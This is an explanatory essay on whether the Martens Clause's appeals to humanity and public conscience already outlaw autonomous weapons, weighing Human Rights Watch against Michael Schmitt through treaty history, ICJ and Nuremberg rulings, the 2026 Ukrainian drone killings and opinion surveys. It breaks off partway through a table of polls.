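# The Martens Clause and the "dictates of public conscience" argument against autonomous weapons

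## The clause, the weapons and the law they meet

The Martens Clause is a treaty provision under which people in war remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, argues that weapons which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control violate the clause, and that states should ban them. The United States government and some military lawyers answer that the clause does not ban any weapon.

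The argument goes back to November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. *Losing Humanity* said that autonomous weapons would break several better-known rules of international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct and weapons in armed conflict) and, more cautiously, that they "might contravene the Martens Clause". Michael Schmitt, chairman of the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), calling the proposed ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". *Heed the Call*, published five years later, was a full report on the clause.

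### Two wordings

Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It appears in the preamble to that year's *Convention with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land*. The modern version is in Article 1(2) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I.

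| | 1899 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued" | No limit |
| Gap | Cases "not included in the Regulations adopted by them" | Cases "not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements" |
| People protected | "populations and belligerents" | "civilians and combatants" |
| Custom | "usages established between civilized nations" | "established custom" |
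| Humanity | "the laws of humanity" | "the principles of humanity" |
| Conscience | "the requirements of the public conscience" | "the dictates of public conscience" |

Martens wrote the clause as a stopgap, to last until states produced a fuller code. The drafters of 1977 dropped the time limit. They also restricted the clause to cases not covered by the 1977 text or any other international agreement, so it applies to fewer cases as treaties multiply. The change from "requirements" to "dictates" is smaller than it looks, because the French text of 1899 has *exigences* and the English text of the revised Hague convention, *War on Land* (1907), already had "dictates".

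Every version of the clause places people under "principles" of international law that come from custom, humanity and conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether humanity and conscience add anything to custom.

The first, customary international law, is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. It can bind a state that never joined the relevant treaty. For example, Schmitt notes that the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but that custom binds it to the same prohibition on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. General rules like this one also apply to new weapons. A customary rule about a specific new weapon is less likely to exist, because states have had little time to develop a practice, so campaigners appeal to humanity and conscience.

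### The quarrel at The Hague

When Martens spoke, the conference was divided over military occupation, not weapons. The great powers wanted a treaty that set out the rights and duties of an occupying army. According to Human Rights Watch, the smaller states refused to turn into law parts of an earlier political declaration that they thought protected civilians too little. The sharpest disagreement was over civilians who took up arms against an occupier. The great powers considered them criminals whom an army could execute on capture, while the smaller states wanted them recognized as lawful combatants.

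Martens's compromise left that question open but denied that the treaty's silence meant no protection. The preamble first declares that unforeseen cases should not "be left to the arbitrary judgment of the military Commanders". The clause comes next, followed by a sentence that people quoting the clause usually omit, which says that Articles I and II of the Regulations must be understood "in this sense especially". Those articles define belligerents as armies, militias that meet certain conditions, and inhabitants who rise against an invader before the occupation begins. Neither article covered a villager who took up arms after that point outside such a militia, but the clause gave him a basis for claiming protection.

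Not everyone accepts that this was a fair bargain. Human Rights Watch acknowledges a minority of sceptical scholars and quotes one, Rotem Giladi, from a 2014 article on the clause's origins. In Giladi's account, Martens's answer to Belgium's objections was "anything but conciliatory" and was meant to advance rules on occupation that suited an expanding Russian empire. Giladi calls it "power politics veiled by humanitarian rhetoric". If he is right, nobody should cite noble origins in support of the clause. The legal argument is less affected, because states agreed to the words afresh when they put them into a new treaty in 1977, whatever Martens had wanted in 1899.

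### From preamble to article

The clause's legal effect depends partly on whether a treaty places it in an operative article, which binds the parties, or in the preamble. A preamble states why the parties made the treaty and helps lawyers interpret it, but, as Human Rights Watch concedes, it sets no binding rules.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 include the clause in operative articles on denunciation (a state's withdrawal from the treaty), which provide that a state that leaves remains bound by the principles of the law of nations. Additional Protocol I moved the clause into its first article, "General principles and scope of application", so that it applies across the whole treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of this law, gave two reasons for the move in its 1987 commentary. The first is that no code is complete, so nobody should assume that whatever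 the treaties fail to prohibit is allowed. The second is that the principles should apply "regardless of subsequent developments of types of situation or technology". The second reason helps the case for applying the clause to a new weapon, but it comes from a commentary, and the article it comments on does not bind the United States as treaty law.

Human Rights Watch adds that most treaties banning weapons since 1925 include the clause "in various forms", with the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention as a notable exception. Of the six preambles it lists, only those of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions repeat the full formula about cases not covered. The others borrow a phrase, such as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and "the role of public conscience" in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. This is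 decent evidence that states like to invoke conscience when they ban a weapon, but in each of those treaties the ban itself is in articles that states negotiated separately.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) matters most for autonomous weapons because states have held most of their talks on them under it. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons, including fragments that X-rays cannot detect and, since 1995, blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. They began formal talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026), 128 countries were to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on these weapons.

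### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Schmitt uses the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". This definition expressly includes systems that a person supervises and can override. Official UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

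Human Rights Watch uses a narrower definition, and the difference causes a good deal of misunderstanding. Its "fully autonomous weapon" selects and engages targets without *meaningful human control*, the degree of human judgement over the use of force that campaigners want the law to require. States and lawyers still disagree about what that degree is. A weapon can therefore be autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but fall outside the ban that Human Rights Watch proposes, if a person keeps enough control over it.

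A swarm of drones that finds and strikes people on its own after a crew launches it at an area is clearly inside both definitions. A gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles, such as the American close-in weapon system, is near the edge. Its operators set parameters such as speed and altitude, and the gun can then fire by itself at whatever matches them. The Pentagon's definition, read literally, covers it, but *Losing Humanity* classed such guns as "automatic weapons defense systems" and left them out of its examination. They shoot at missiles close to their own ship, which is probably why they trouble so few people. A "fire and forget" missile is outside both definitions because it flies itself to a target that a pilot has already picked.

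In the first years of the dispute, both sides said that the weapons they were writing about did not yet exist. Schmitt wrote in 2013 that such weapons had not "even left the drawing board", though he noted in the same article that American forces had for many years operated two human-supervised autonomous systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land. In 2018 Human Rights Watch still wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet".

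That changed in 2026, when two sets of killings in the war in Ukraine became public. The earlier took place about two years before, in a field near Bakhmut. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers there, and artificial intelligence identified the targets. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reported the episode as a manufacturer's claim about a trial, and it is best treated as no more than that, because a drone maker has reasons to say that his drones work.

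The second case has more evidence behind it. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Citing The New York Times, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted "without a human in the loop". The drone ran on a small Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that is available on resale markets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, and that forensic analysis found no link between the drone in flight and a human operator. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

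That drone seems to have been autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because after launch nobody told it which propane tank to hit. But Schmitt describes a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that engages specific targets "or categories of targets that a human operator selects", and propane tanks at a gas station are a category that somebody selected. He adds that even a fully autonomous system needs a person to set its parameters. Whether the drone was autonomous therefore depends on whether choosing a kind of target in a given place amounts to choosing the target. For Human Rights Watch it would not, because a human must make the final decision in the individual attack.

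It is hard to say how common such attacks have become. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, but that phrase also covers machines that only help a human pilot. In the same report, President Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

These deaths refute Schmitt's objection that a ban was premature because nobody knew what form the weapons would take. They don't affect his related point that some autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians than the weapons armies use now.

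### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Even if the account from Zaporizhzhia is right in every detail, the drone would not necessarily be an illegal weapon. Whether a weapon is unlawful in itself (lawyers say "per se"), so that nobody may use it against anyone, is a separate question from whether a particular use of a lawful weapon breaks the law. Schmitt, who accuses *Losing Humanity* of blurring the two, compares a rifle with a biological weapon. A soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle is using a lawful weapon unlawfully, whereas a biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy troops.

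Three rules do most of the work:

- *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter.
- *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.
- The rule against *unnecessary suffering* forbids weapons and methods that make combatants' injuries worse for no military purpose.

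Proportionality is a test of each particular attack. The rule against unnecessary suffering can prohibit a weapon outright, but it concerns the injury the weapon causes, and Schmitt reasons that the injury is the same whether a person or a program chose the target. A drone that scattered undetectable fragments would be unlawful because of the fragments, whether or not it was autonomous.

The rule of distinction applies both to weapons themselves and to how they are used. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or control its effects. If an attacker could aim a weapon but does not, only that use is unlawful. Schmitt's example is the Scud missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile was inaccurate, but an army could lawfully fire it at troops in open desert. Iraq acted unlawfully by firing it at cities, where it could not reliably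 hit military targets.

From this Schmitt concludes that even a machine with no ability to tell a soldier from a civilian can be a lawful weapon, since an army might send it against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from any shipping route. On his test, a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if, given its intended use, it could not discriminate in any circumstances. Because the test depends on intended use, an anti-personnel system designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Schmitt therefore accepts that an autonomous weapon could be unlawful in itself, but he considers the likelihood "very low".

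By that reasoning, the Zaporizhzhia drone is probably lawful as a weapon, because the same machine could burn a fuel depot with no civilians near it. Sending it to a gas station in a city falls under the rules on use, so the lawyer would ask whether the tanks were a military objective and what harm the operators should have expected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that those rules are adequate here. He argues that they assume a person decides on each attack, whereas these operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and nobody could watch what the drone did next. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, Schmitt answers that whoever deploys the system stays responsible for the result.

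The Martens Clause applies only to cases that treaties do not cover, so it may not apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch accepts that distinction and proportionality apply to these weapons, but "only in general terms", and treats the lack of any specific rule as the gap that the clause exists to fill. That argument fails if general rules are enough to cover a case.

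## Whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful

Anyone who wants to prove that the clause already makes autonomous weapons illegal needs four premises:

1. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons.
2. Where treaties leave such a gap, a weapon that conflicts with the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience is unlawful.
3. Autonomous weapons conflict with the principles of humanity.
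4. Autonomous weapons conflict with the dictates of public conscience.

Under the second premise, a conflict with either standard is enough to make the weapons illegal, so critics of the argument have to rebut both claims of conflict. But if that premise is false, even a conflict with both standards would show only that the weapons are objectionable, not that they are illegal.

Human Rights Watch endorses only part of the argument. *Heed the Call* asserts that the weapons "would contravene both prongs" of the clause, but it is much more cautious about the clause's legal force. It reports that experts disagree, without taking a side, and claims that "at a minimum" the clause gives states factors to consider. It then calls for a treaty, which in 2018 meant a new CCW protocol by the end of 2019.

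Some governments hold that the Martens Clause only points to customary law. If they are right, the clause does not even create a duty to weigh humanity or conscience.

The request for a treaty is also awkward for the argument that autonomous weapons are already unlawful. Schmitt remarked that if the weapons could not meet the legal standards cited in the 2012 report, customary law would already forbid them, with or without a ban. Campaigners can answer that states often put existing law into treaties. But judges may draw a different conclusion. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice (1996) took the Assembly's yearly requests for a convention against nuclear weapons as a sign of what many states wanted, not as proof of an existing ban.

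### Whether existing law covers the case

Schmitt raised his objection while discussing legal reviews, the checks that states make before they field a weapon. *Losing Humanity* had called for reviewers to test weapons against the clause. The US Air Force instruction that Schmitt cites has reviewers ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether an attacker can direct it at a military objective. It does not list humanity or conscience as separate tests.

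Schmitt thinks the list is adequate. He argues that the clause, by its own terms, applies only where treaty law is absent. It is a "failsafe mechanism" for gaps, not a principle that lawyers must consider in every case. The gaps were large in 1899, but "a rich fabric of treaty law" now governs weapons, including limits on incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions that would apply if a state put them on an autonomous system. The general rules of Additional Protocol I and the many customary rules formed since 1899 restrict weapons further. A future weapon could in theory comply with all of these rules and still violate the clause, but Schmitt calls the likelihood "exceptionally low". *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013) repeats the argument almost word for word, and *Heed the Call* responds to that version.

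The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons "do not provide specific law on fully autonomous weapons", and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen a robot that decides for itself when to use force.

Much depends on what "covered" means. If a case is covered whenever some rule applies to it, then distinction and proportionality cover every possible weapon, and the clause never applies to one. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 1996 opinion, in which the Court applied the general rules to nuclear weapons and, in the same part, wrote that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted". The narrower reading, that a case is covered only when a treaty names the weapon, would leave every new kind of gun uncovered until a treaty mentioned it, which nobody believes.

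A more sensible test is whether the existing rules answer the question the weapon raises. The treaties on Schmitt's list govern what an autonomous weapon may carry. An incendiary bomb is subject to the same limits whether a pilot or a program chooses where it falls, and none of those treaties deals with whether a program may choose. If that is the question, the treaties leave a gap. A supporter of Schmitt could reply that the law regulates results, so it already covers the matter by requiring the same results from every attacker.

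The Court's own use of the clause gives that reply some support, since it cited the clause as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. Judge Schwebel's dissent likewise took the clause to imply that old principles govern weapons invented later. Both used it to show that general law covers new weapons, whereas Human Rights Watch uses it to argue that this law has gaps. Human Rights Watch is probably right that the clause applies to autonomous weapons, but that helps its case very little if the clause only refers lawyers back to the general rules.

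### The clause as a reminder

*The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) pointed out soon after the Court's opinion that the clause has no agreed interpretation. On the narrow reading, it is only a reminder to states that customary law continues to apply to matters that treaties do not cover.

Britain's pleading in the nuclear weapons case accepted that the lack of a treaty ban does not make weapons lawful, but held that the Martens Clause "does not, on its own, establish their illegality". On this view, if no treaty bans a weapon, a lawyer must find a customary rule against it. Human Rights Watch quotes the pleading from a 2000 article by the jurist Theodor Meron. Russia went further and told the Court that the clause was redundant, because states had completed the code of war in 1949 and 1977. Ticehurst reasonably dismisses this, since states restated the clause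 on both occasions.

The usual objection to the narrow reading is that it makes part of the clause redundant. The clause lists custom, humanity and conscience, and if the last two are merely parts of custom, the drafters could have listed only custom. Lawyers normally assume that every term in a text has a meaning. Human Rights Watch cites a 1934 opinion by Judge Anzilotti of the Permanent Court of International Justice, who wrote that one "should not lightly admit" that a legal text contains superfluous words.

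This argument is good but not decisive. "Lightly" leaves room for exceptions, and treaties do contain reminders, such as the denunciation articles of the Geneva Conventions, which preserve a departing state's other obligations. Even under the narrow reading, the clause has some effect, because it blocks the inference that whatever the treaties omit is allowed.

The best argument for the narrow reading is that it respects state consent. On the dominant view of international law, states are bound by the treaties they join and by customs they have accepted or at least not resisted. The United States told the Court that no custom against nuclear weapons could form over the objections of the nuclear states. If public conscience could make law by itself, other countries could outlaw a weapon whose owners had never agreed to give it up. Britain and the United States would consider that a defect,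 but Ticehurst considers it the clause's great merit, because otherwise the states with the strongest armies can veto the rules that restrain them. That is an attractive reason to want the clause to have independent force, but it does not show that states ever gave it any.

Ticehurst also reports a practical objection from the lawyer Christopher Greenwood, who considers public conscience "too vague a concept" to support a separate rule of law.

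### Humanity and conscience as law

Judge Shahabuddeen's dissent from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion makes the fullest case for the independent reading, on which humanity and conscience can outlaw a weapon by themselves. He starts from the majority's view that the clause is itself a rule of customary law. (As customary law, it also binds the United States.) He argues that a rule must require something of states, and that the clause would require nothing of its own if it only reminded them of duties that exist elsewhere.

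He next argues from the word "remain". People can remain under the protection only of principles that already exist, so the drafters must have thought that principles of humanity and conscience were already in force. He also denies that a principle counts only if it comes from custom, humanity and conscience together. Custom alone is enough to make a customary rule, so requiring all three would make humanity and conscience pointless.

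At The Hague, the Belgian delegate Auguste Beernaert opposed two of the draft articles on belligerents. After the conference adopted Martens's declaration, he announced that he could vote for them. Custom would have protected Belgians with or without the declaration, so Shahabuddeen concludes that Beernaert must have believed it added something. He may have, but delegates also change their votes because a declaration gives them something to show at home, and Beernaert's vote is consistent with either reason.

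Under the independent reading, a court would decide, as a question of fact, what public conscience requires. It would use what Shahabuddeen calls "sources which speak with authority" and count governments' views as evidence of conscience. It would not need to find *opinio juris* against the particular weapon.

The difference is clearest in how the judges treated the same General Assembly resolutions. The majority asked whether the resolutions showed that states believed nuclear weapons were already illegal, and found that they fell short because of the many negative votes and abstentions. Shahabuddeen asked whether they showed what the world's conscience would tolerate. A 1983 resolution condemning nuclear war as "contrary to human conscience and reason" was good evidence of that, although it was not unanimous.

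Supporters of this reading also cite the Krupp case, which contains the judicial statement that best fits the second premise. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg, trying the industrialist Alfried Krupp and eleven of his firm's officials, described the preamble that contains the clause as "much more than a pious declaration". It said that the preamble made custom, humanity and conscience "the legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover.

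The Krupp tribunal's remark that the clause provides a yardstick for gaps in the rules is weak evidence that the clause can make a weapon unlawful. According to *The Krupp Trial* (1948), a report of the case, the convictions were for plunder and the use of forced labour, and nobody asked the tribunal whether a weapon was lawful. On plunder, the tribunal had detailed articles of the Hague Regulations to apply, which it called "clear and unequivocal" in an extract reprinted in the ICRC's *The Krupp Trial*. A court with clear rules does not need a yardstick for gaps, so the remark had little or no effect on the decision, at least on that charge.

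The 1996 opinion is the better test because it concerned a weapon. The International Court of Justice praised the clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", a phrase campaigners often quote, but did not use the clause to prohibit anything. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaty or custom. They split seven to seven on the next point, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using such weapons would "generally be contrary" to humanitarian law, but that it could not say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

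The Court never asked whether nuclear weapons failed the tests of humanity and conscience, as it should have if those tests were independent. It did not reject the independent reading either, and Ticehurst is right that the opinion left the clause's meaning unclear. Still, the Court had Shahabuddeen's argument available and declined to apply these tests even to a weapon able to end civilization. Lawyers would have a harder time persuading it to apply them to a drone. Shahabuddeen himself relied heavily on the "annihilation of mankind", and he warned that his conclusion need not extend even to other weapons of mass destruction that no treaty had banned.

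The ICRC has become less definite over time. Its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, states that a weapon outside existing rules "would be considered contrary to the Martens clause" if it contravenes humanity or public conscience in itself, which is roughly the independent reading. In a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC described a "debate" over whether the clause is a binding yardstick or "an ethical guideline", and added only that humanity and conscience have driven states to negotiate weapons treaties. The 2018 paper does not withdraw the earlier statement, but citing the 2006 guide as the ICRC's settled view is incomplete without mentioning the later paper.

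### A guide for doubtful rules

Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, took a middle position in 2000. As Human Rights Watch quotes him, humanity and conscience offer "fundamental guidance" for interpretation, and lawyers should interpret the rules of humanitarian law to agree with them "in case of doubt". This reading gives effect to every word of the clause without letting judges create prohibitions from public feeling. It is also consistent with the Court's opinion, although the Court did not adopt it.

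Shahabuddeen objects that no clause was needed for this purpose, because humanity underlies all of humanitarian law and judges would consult it anyway. He may be right about humanity, but it is much less obvious that judges would consult public conscience without being told to. Most treaties also contain a few provisions that a good judge would have followed even if they had not been written down.

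Cassese's reading of the clause applies only "in case of doubt", so a lawyer must first find a rule whose meaning is uncertain. Human Rights Watch goes beyond Cassese when it infers that international law should not "condone" any technology that raises concerns under the clause.

Existing law requires an attacker to direct each attack at a specific military objective. It does not settle whether the operators at Zaporizhzhia did so when they chose propane tanks as a category and left the drone to find one. A lawyer could use humanity and conscience to argue for the stricter answer, and to argue that the person who judges proportionality must do so close to the moment of attack. These interpretations could rule out many uses of autonomous weapons, perhaps most uses in cities. They would not make the weapons unlawful in themselves, because a drone hunting warships far from any civilian would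 satisfy even the stricter rule.

### What the blinding-laser ban proves

Campaigners' favourite precedent is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers. States banned these weapons before any army had used them widely, and the people who argued for the ban used the clause's vocabulary. Speakers at ICRC expert meetings called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable". The ICRC ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and a UN agency told the 1995 review conference that the lasers were "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity".

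None of this shows that the clause had already prohibited blinding lasers. The ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck was advising people who were making law when she said in 1991 that decisions to restrict a weapon "may be based on policy considerations" and asked states to take the clause's criteria particularly into account. The European Parliament came closest to asserting illegality, declaring that deliberate blinding contravened custom, humanity and conscience. But it did so in December 1995, two months after states had adopted the protocol, in a resolution urging them to ratify it. The episode is good evidence that appeals to humanity and conscience can prompt a treaty, which is all that *Heed the Call* needs to show when it asks for one.

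It is unclear how far the blinding-laser precedent applies to autonomous weapons. Schmitt calls it the only contemporary case of a ban before fielding, and an easy one, because lasers that blind temporarily can usually do the same military job. States therefore gave up very little. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers are one specific type of weapon while autonomous weapons are a broad class, but argues that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be right, but it also means states would give up more by agreeing to a ban. The killings that became public in 2026 also mean that a ban can no longer come before the first use of autonomous weapons.

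### A drone that spares civilians

The three readings lead to different conclusions about a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. A hypothetical drone searches part of a city for mobile rocket launchers and attacks them without further human action. Over many comparable missions, it kills half as many civilians as pilots and ground troops do. Its warhead is conventional, and every attack is proportionate.

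No record exists of autonomous weapons reducing civilian harm, but there are arguments that they could. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) argue that a faster system leaves less time for civilians to wander into the area between identifying a target and firing. They note that in Libya in 2011, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to accurately hit vehicles moving through a populated city. A machine also feels no panic or desire for revenge, and an army that is not risking its own soldiers has less reason to respond to a threat with heavy fire. However, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman acknowledged that no weapon could yet estimate civilian harm as part of its own targeting decisions.

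Under the narrow reading, the drone is lawful. No treaty bans it, and no general practice of states, accepted as law, forbids it. Schmitt also lists an existing rule against using a weapon when another available weapon would achieve a similar military advantage at less risk to civilians. A commander who had both the drone and a bomber might therefore have to send the drone.

The interpretive reading probably also leaves the weapon lawful, with conditions. Suppose a commander approves a two-hour search of a district, and it is doubtful whether this counts as judging the proportionality of each strike within it. The principle of humanity then supports both a stricter rule, which keeps a person closer to the decision, and a looser one, which lets the army use the weapon that kills fewer people. A lawyer might settle on a smaller area and a shorter search rather than a ban, since it would be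 strange to use a principle of humanity to prohibit the drone while still allowing a bomber that kills more people.

This drone can be unlawful in itself only on the independent reading. Human Rights Watch argues that even weapons that adequately protected life "would be incapable of respecting human dignity", because a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes. If that is correct and the clause has independent force, the army must use the bomber instead of the drone, although more civilians will die. Defenders of this result have to explain why a clause that places civilians "under the protection" of humanity should require it.

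Shahabuddeen's approach need not produce that result. He thought that the same principles could permit a method of warfare in one age and prohibit it in another, as the world's tolerance of it changed. A court following him would have to determine whether this particular drone, given its casualty figures, offends the public conscience. People who dislike autonomous weapons in general might prefer it to the bomber.

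## What humanity and public conscience demand, and how to tell

In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch interprets the principles of humanity as requiring anyone who uses force to treat others humanely and to respect human life and dignity. It defends the third premise by arguing that a machine can do neither.

### Compassion and judgement

Humane treatment, on this account, takes both compassion and judgement. Compassion motivates a soldier to limit harm, because someone who has known pain can imagine it in another person, and so would rather capture an enemy than wound him, and rather wound him than kill him. The soldier also needs judgement to see what harm is likely and how to avoid it. A machine feels nothing and follows instructions written before the fight began. Human Rights Watch adds that most people have an inborn resistance to killing, and cites Dave Grossman, a former US Army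 Ranger, who wrote that many soldiers will die before they overcome it.

The legal basis for this is weak. Human Rights Watch takes its meaning of "humanity" partly from dictionaries, and the rules on humane treatment that it cites mostly protect prisoners, the wounded and others in an army's hands. An army must feed captured soldiers, for example, even though it could lawfully have shot them while they were fighting. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, pointed out in a 2017 post for the ICRC's blog that "principles of humanity" has a narrower meaning in humanitarian law, which is that the methods of war are not unlimited. This amounts roughly to distinction, proportionality and the avoidance of evil means. If that is all the phrase means, the third premise adds little to the ordinary rules, which Schmitt thinks autonomous weapons can satisfy.

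The claim about judgement depends on what machines can do. Critics complained early on that supporters of a ban "fail to take account of likely developments" in technology. Human Rights Watch (2016) answered that reason and judgement are so hard to program that the weapons would probably be unable to follow the law reliably. AI progress could prove that forecast wrong. In 2018 the main evidence was a review by the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who found that robots had shown anything like ethical behaviour only in constrained settings. Her review predates today's general-purpose AI models, so it is a poor guide to what machines can do in 2026. But the weapons that armies field may be much cruder than the best AI. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, ran on a small computer and failed to clear a building.

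It is less obvious whether the claim about compassion also depends on technology. If compassion matters because it leads soldiers to hold their fire, a machine that held its fire as often would do just as well without feeling anything. Human Rights Watch itself grants that a machine's freedom from fear and anger has some advantages. If compassion matters even when it makes no difference to who gets hurt, the objection is about dignity.

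### Dignity

Better targeting cannot answer the dignity claim. According to Human Rights Watch, before killing, "an actor must truly understand the value of a human life". A machine does not, so it treats the people it kills as objects, even if it hits only enemy soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told CCW delegates in 2016 that such people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, call objections like this "non-contingent", because they hold however good the technology gets. (The claim does assume that no machine could ever understand what a death means, but that is a question about minds rather than about accuracy.)

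Missiles and mines don't understand anything either, so if a weapon's lack of understanding offends dignity, nearly every weapon does.

Human Rights Watch can reply that a missile does not decide anything. A person who knows what death is chose the target and fired, whereas nobody with that knowledge makes the final decision about the people an autonomous weapon kills. This is a good answer for missiles but an awkward one for mines, since nobody chooses a mine's victim. Campaigners can accept that their argument also counts against anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned. But it applies equally to anti-vehicle mines, which the 1997 treaty does not ban.

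Artillery is a harder case. Human Rights Watch writes that a killing violates dignity if the killer ignores the worth of the individual victim. Taken literally, that rules out shelling a trench, because the gunners don't know who is in it and don't weigh the worth of each man there. Artillery can meet the standard only if it is enough that a person knew people would die in that place and judged the attack justified. But a commander who launches an autonomous swarm at an area, knowing it will kill the soldiers there, has done the same.

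Unlike the swarm, a rifleman or drone pilot might relent on seeing a man drop his weapon. That is probably why replacing the pilot troubles people more than the shell ever did. So the dignity claim is strongest when it concerns how long before a death a person may make the decision that causes it, and in how little detail, though the Martens Clause gives no way to measure either.

The dignity argument also applies only to weapons that kill people, since a gun that shoots down missiles doesn't offend anyone's dignity. The ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which fits the argument better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

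### Where to look for a public conscience

No version of the clause defines public conscience. Human Rights Watch takes it to mean shared moral guidelines, and looks for them in the opinions of the public, experts and governments. It draws on the jurist Theodor Meron, who saw a role for public opinion in developing the law and thought that consulting a range of views guards against immoral ones, whether governments or peoples hold them.

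Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who commented on the 2018 report before publication, sets a stricter standard. He holds that conscience implies "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they might malfunction has an opinion that is not necessarily a matter of conscience. Asaro therefore considers polls insufficient and would also look at public debate, scholarship, art, and the forums where states and individuals argue the question.

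Human Rights Watch thinks that experts' statements reflect conscience better than surveys do, since experts have thought about the question for longer. It cites an open letter against the weapons that more than 3,500 scientists had signed by 2018, a declaration by over 160 faith leaders and a letter from Nobel peace laureates. But an open letter records only the people who agree with it, so 3,500 signatures don't show what most scientists think. Some of the signatories were also campaigners. Two organisations behind the laureates' letter sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded and coordinated. That isn't improper, but a campaign's own letters are weak evidence of what everyone else believes. Sparrow has the opposite worry, that experts on new weapons tend to live in the powerful countries developing them and are often close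 to the military.

Governments speak for whole populations, but they also want to equip their own armies and restrain their rivals. A state may object to a weapon because it thinks the weapon is wrong or because it expects another state to have it first. Human Rights Watch adds that governments' opinions can help to show *opinio juris*. If so, they are already evidence of customary law, and treating them as evidence of public conscience too would count them twice.

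Sparrow proposes distinguishing "the conscience of the public", a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusion of an open and inclusive deliberation. People who want to convince others have to give reasons, and this can move them from their own interests towards the common good. The more perspectives the deliberation includes, the more confidence its conclusion deserves. This account explains better than the alternatives why conscience might have an authority that a headcount lacks. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody declares when the deliberation has ended or what it concluded. In practice, a court would have to rely on polls, experts and governments as evidence of where the deliberation was heading. Sparrow has argued against the weapons elsewhere, but in that post he did not try to show that the public conscience forbids them.

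### What the polls asked

Human Rights Watch relied mainly on three surveys, by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, the Open Roboethics Initiative and the polling company Ipsos.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans, weighted to match the population | Views on the "trend toward using" completely autonomous "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots" | 55% |
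| Open Roboethics, 2015 | Over 1,000 people in 54 countries | Views on developing and using "lethal autonomous weapons systems" | 56% |
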